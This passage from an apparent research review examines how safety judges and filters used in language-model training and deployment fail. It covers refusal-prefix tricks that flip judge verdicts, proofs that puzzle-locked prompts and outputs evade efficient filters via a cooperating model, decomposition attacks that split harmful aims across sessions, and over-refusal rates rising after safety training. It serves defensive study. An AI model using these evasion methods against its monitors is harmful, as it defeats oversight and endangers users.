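When gpt-oss labeled the responses, passed harm rose in both WildGuard runs, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%), even though WildGuard's row in the table looks reassuring. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, as early versions of Llama 2-Chat sometimes did. Qwen3Guard marked only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team using it as the sole reference would have seen no problem.

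Gao (2026) tested this weakness in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* by adding one sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that three small language-model judges had correctly flagged. The harmful text stayed the same, but between 39% and 88% of the verdicts flipped to safe. HarmBench's dedicated classifier almost never changed its verdict, but a short suffix optimised using the classifier's own weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases.

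The three language-model judges were unreliable even without these additions. On 596 human-labelled responses, they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones, while the HarmBench classifier caught 97%. Gao didn't tune the judges' instructions, which may explain some of the misses. Still, a policy trained against such a judge could learn to add an apology and keep the harmful content.

Judges can also flag harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges against human labels on attacked models' responses and found their accuracy close to chance. Another judge had already flagged all of the responses, so the result mainly reflects false alarms. Agreement between the judges wasn't a reliable sign that they were right. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges overrate the harm in responses that agree to a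 harmful request but contain nothing useful. In training, false alarms like these would discourage some harmless answers, which is a different problem from confident misses, which would reward harmful answers.

### Safety, helpfulness and the missing attacker

Adding the helpfulness term gave the best overall result for Llama. HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% in the finished policies, and on ordinary requests a judge preferred their answers to the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons. Without the term, the preference rates were 23% and 34%.

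Refusals increased more for Qwen. With the helpfulness term, attack success fell from 24.0% to 2.7% in one run and 11.7% in the other, but refusals of OR-Bench's hardest borderline prompts rose from 18% to 70% and 27%, respectively. Results also varied widely during training. The Llama run that finished at 1.7% attack success had been at 11.0% a hundred steps earlier, so the final figures depend partly on when training stopped.

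HarmBench attack success in this study is weak evidence about disguised attacks, because the evaluation used 300 harmful requests that no attacker had rewritten. Some of the training prompts were probably disguised, since WildJailbreak supplied part of the pool, but Lee and colleagues don't report passed harm separately for them. The policies were also small, and each variant had only two runs per policy at the main settings.

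The prompts were fixed in advance, and each run used each prompt at most once. An attacker trained alongside the policy could keep reusing wording that drew harmful answers. But if the same judge scored the attacker, as in Self-RedTeam, the attacker would get little reward for drawing harmful answers that the judge misses. Finding Jev's blind spot this way would require scoring the attacker with a judge that doesn't share it.

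## Proofs that prompt and output filters can fail

Better training might remove many, but perhaps not all, of a judge's blind spots. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can catch all harmful prompts or responses. Their theorems concern deployment, where a prompt filter checks each message before the model receives it and an output filter checks each response before the user sees it. A reward gate makes similar judgements in training, but under easier conditions.

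### A prompt that no fast filter can recognise

The prompt theorem assumes a varied source of harmless prompts, nearly all of which the filter must let through. Without this requirement, the filter could reject everything. The theorem also assumes that the filter's developers can test how the model responds to prompts but can't inspect its weights, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model.

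Under these conditions, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make it answer harmful requests. The prompts are computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones, meaning that telling them apart would take more computation than the filter can perform.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $r$ is a random number, and the solution is

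$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This is the remainder after squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved this, but decades of experience in cryptography support it.

The model has time for about $t$ steps, and the filter has time for fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and $t$ were a million, the filter would have fewer than 1,000 steps. In outline, the proof works like this:

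1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, and the result looks like random digits to anyone who hasn't solved it.
2. A language model normally uses random digits to choose among likely next words. The attacker uses the locked request instead, which produces a prompt that reads like any other harmless one.
3. The specially built model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside.

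Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold against any filter running in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficient computation. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model instead publishes a key, the proof needs public-key encryption. Both versions require a model built to cooperate with the attacker.

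### A response whose harm appears later

The output filter receives both the prompt and the response, and it can run longer than the model. The output theorem concerns harm that is hard to judge, because such a filter would be easy to build if harm were easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

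The output-filter proof hides harmful content in a response behind a puzzle, much as the prompt-filter proof hides a request. Anyone who spends enough time can solve the puzzle, but solving it takes longer than the filter can run. A revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that output filters can fail whenever they have less computing power than whoever uses the output.

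The proof constructs its measure of harm along with the model, and that measure counts a response as harmful because of the content locked inside it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem with harm as a yes-or-no property instead of a score, which is closer to the labels that many safety judges give. Both versions show that there is some harm no efficient filter can detect. They do not show this for phishing emails, which a judge can read because their victims must be able to read them.

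In the prompt proof, the model's final answer is also readable, because it is the answer the model would have given to the plain harmful request. A response-level gate with an ordinary judge could therefore catch the attack, even though a fast prompt-level gate that relied on the prompt's text could not.

### What the theorems leave open

The prompt theorem shows that, for every honest model, someone could build a malicious version that defeats the filter. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that this doesn't imply that attackers can break any particular deployed model. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although adversarial inputs might fool that filter too.

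Ball and colleagues argue that a weaker filter is realistic because large filters are slow and expensive. They tested 1,097 jailbreak prompts on Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, and 34% got through. When they encoded the prompts in simple ways, between 66% and 88% got through. But these encodings take very little computation to undo, so a filter trained to decode them might have caught many more. The experiment shows a weakness in one filter, but not the computational hardness in the theorem.

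### Which premises hold in training

The prompt theorem assumes that the filter must tell from the text alone whether a prompt came from the harmless source or the adversarial one. A trainer who generated the prompt by rewriting a known seed already knows the source, so gating by the seed's class removes this assumption. However, checking that the rewrite kept the seed's meaning still depends on the text. A perfectly disguised prompt could fail that check, and the trainer might then discard a very useful prompt.

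A judge as strong as the policy removes the gap in computing power, which depends on more than model size. In Self-RedTeam, the judge is about as large as the main policies, but only the policy reasons before answering, so the policy may use more computation on a disguised prompt than the judge does.

Giving the judge more time can also close that gap. A judge used in training can spend minutes on one prompt because, unlike a live filter, it doesn't delay responses to users. A judge that can run longer than the policy has time to solve any puzzle the policy can solve.

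The output theorem still holds for a stronger judge or a longer time limit, because the attacker can always choose a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the limit allows. The policy can make the puzzle without having to solve it. But training alone seems unlikely to produce responses with locked content. A judge that can't distinguish them from harmless responses should give both the same score on average, so the reward wouldn't favour the locked version. Harmful content that the judge can read but fails to recognise is a more practical concern.

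A trainer also has access to the policy's weights. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't guarantee safety and that a model's judgement has to be part of the model. Reinforcement learning is one way to build in that judgement, so their theorems aren't an argument against safety training. They are relevant only to whether the gate can assign the right rewards.

If an attacker model writes new prompts without seeds, the trainer no longer knows which ones are harmful. Labelling them all harmful would teach the policy to refuse any harmless ones among them, so the gate has to rely on the text, as a live filter does. A strong judge with plenty of time still helps against hidden requests, but no amount of computation can reveal which of two people sent the same words.

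### Harm assembled from harmless answers

Even without cryptography, an attacker can get past a judge that scores each response separately. Someone who wants a phishing email could ask for an ordinary software update notice and then edit it into one. The notice is harmless, so a response-level gate should reward it, and penalising it would make the policy less useful to others who need one.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this kind of splitting helps. They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weaker models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, it got 50.6% right. The best conventional jailbreak reached 18.7%. A model could also get some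 questions right by guessing, so the gain over the weak model alone is smaller than the difference between 1.3% and 50.6% suggests.

Splitting helped much less with o3-mini, which already answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The method therefore seems most useful against models that reliably refuse the whole request.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral questions and asked each one in a separate session. The eight models they tested answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. Another model then combined the answers, and four language-model judges compared the results. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers tended to be more useful for the harmful aim.

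GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, yet its combined answers compared well with other models'. A partial answer that is safe by itself can still supply a useful piece of the combined answer. This is a concern for safe-completion training, which encourages partial answers, although Liao and colleagues didn't test whether that training caused the result.

They also prove a bound on the risk. Suppose the attacker asks $k$ questions, and let $\Delta$ measure how far the model's answers are, on average, from the distribution of answers in its training data. The probability that the combined answers produce something forbidden differs from the same probability under the training data by at most

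$$\sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

So the more closely a model imitates its data, the closer its risk comes to the risk already in the data. With five questions, however, the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative once $\Delta$ is 0.4 for a whole answer. Over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.001 per token, so the bound is probably of little use for estimating the size of the risk in real models.

### Judging the whole conversation

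When the requests come in one conversation, a judge can read them together. According to *TRACE* (2026), two benchmarks confirm that making each turn safe doesn't make the whole conversation safe. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that all the tested models gave more actionable help when a task was split into benign-sounding parts.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, compared harmful goals stated in one message with the same goals spread over several turns. The rate of harmful completions rose from 9.9% to 86.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0% to 14.4% for GPT-5-mini. The harm labels came from running WildGuard on the models' responses, so many of the conversations probably contained individual answers that a response-level gate could have caught.

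They then trained a separate monitor, TrajSafe, which reads the conversation in deployment and can advise the assistant before it answers. During training, the monitor's reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - h) + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

where $h$ is a judge's harm score for the whole conversation and $s$ depends on the label of the user's goal, which the monitor never sees. For a malicious goal, $s$ is 0 if the monitor stays silent and 1 if it intervenes once or twice. For a benign goal, $s$ is 1 if it stays silent and less than 0.3 if it intervenes.

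The table applies this reward to a four-turn disguised attack, with invented harm scores.

| Monitor's behaviour | Goal labelled malicious (correct) | Goal labelled benign (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, harm score 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Intervenes once, harm score 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

If the label is wrong, the monitor gains almost no reward by preventing the harm, even though the judge detects it. Judging the whole conversation therefore doesn't solve the problem of labelling the user's aim.

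With known labels, TrajSafe reduced Llama's harmful completions to 9.9% and raised needless refusals only from 8.9% to 11.6%. The best ready-made safety classifier, which also received the full history, left 29.6% of malicious conversations harmful and raised needless refusals to 55.5%. A flag from one of these classifiers only added a warning to the assistant's instructions, so some of the remaining harm may have occurred because the assistant did not follow the warning.

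In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the policy itself on whole conversations. At each turn, the policy assesses the user's intent, commits to a decision such as complying or refusing, and then replies. They tried two rewards, both applied only to the final turn. One comes from a judge that reads the conversation and the last reply. The other depends on whether the policy's decision matches the conversation's seed label. The table gives percentages, with safety averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks.

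| Model and reward | Safe, average | Safe, human-written attacks | Refused safe XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seed label | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, seed label | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |

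Both rewards made the models much safer but also led to considerably more needless refusals. Llama was safer with the judge and Qwen was safer with the seed label, so neither reward was clearly better. The comparison is also confounded, because only the judge's version let the policy redirect a harmful request as well as refuse it. The attacks were scripted in advance, so the results don't show how either version would handle an attacker who adapts.

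When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all the turns, the policy became less safe and more willing to comply. Most early turns are innocuous, so rewarding them equally can obscure the signal from the turn that matters. Finding that turn automatically is difficult. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on transcripts of AI agents. The best scored a harmful split-up task above a benign one about 95% of the time, but all were poor at identifying when the harm began.

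If an attacker asks each question in a new chat, a judge that reviews one conversation at a time still has nothing harmful to detect. Better rewards can't solve this, because the policy receives only the current chat. To block the attack, it would have to refuse the same harmless question from everyone. Brown and colleagues instead propose tracking each account's queries in deployment. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier queries that serve the same hidden aim, so that a safety classifier can judge them together. An attacker who switches between accounts could still prevent the queries from being linked.
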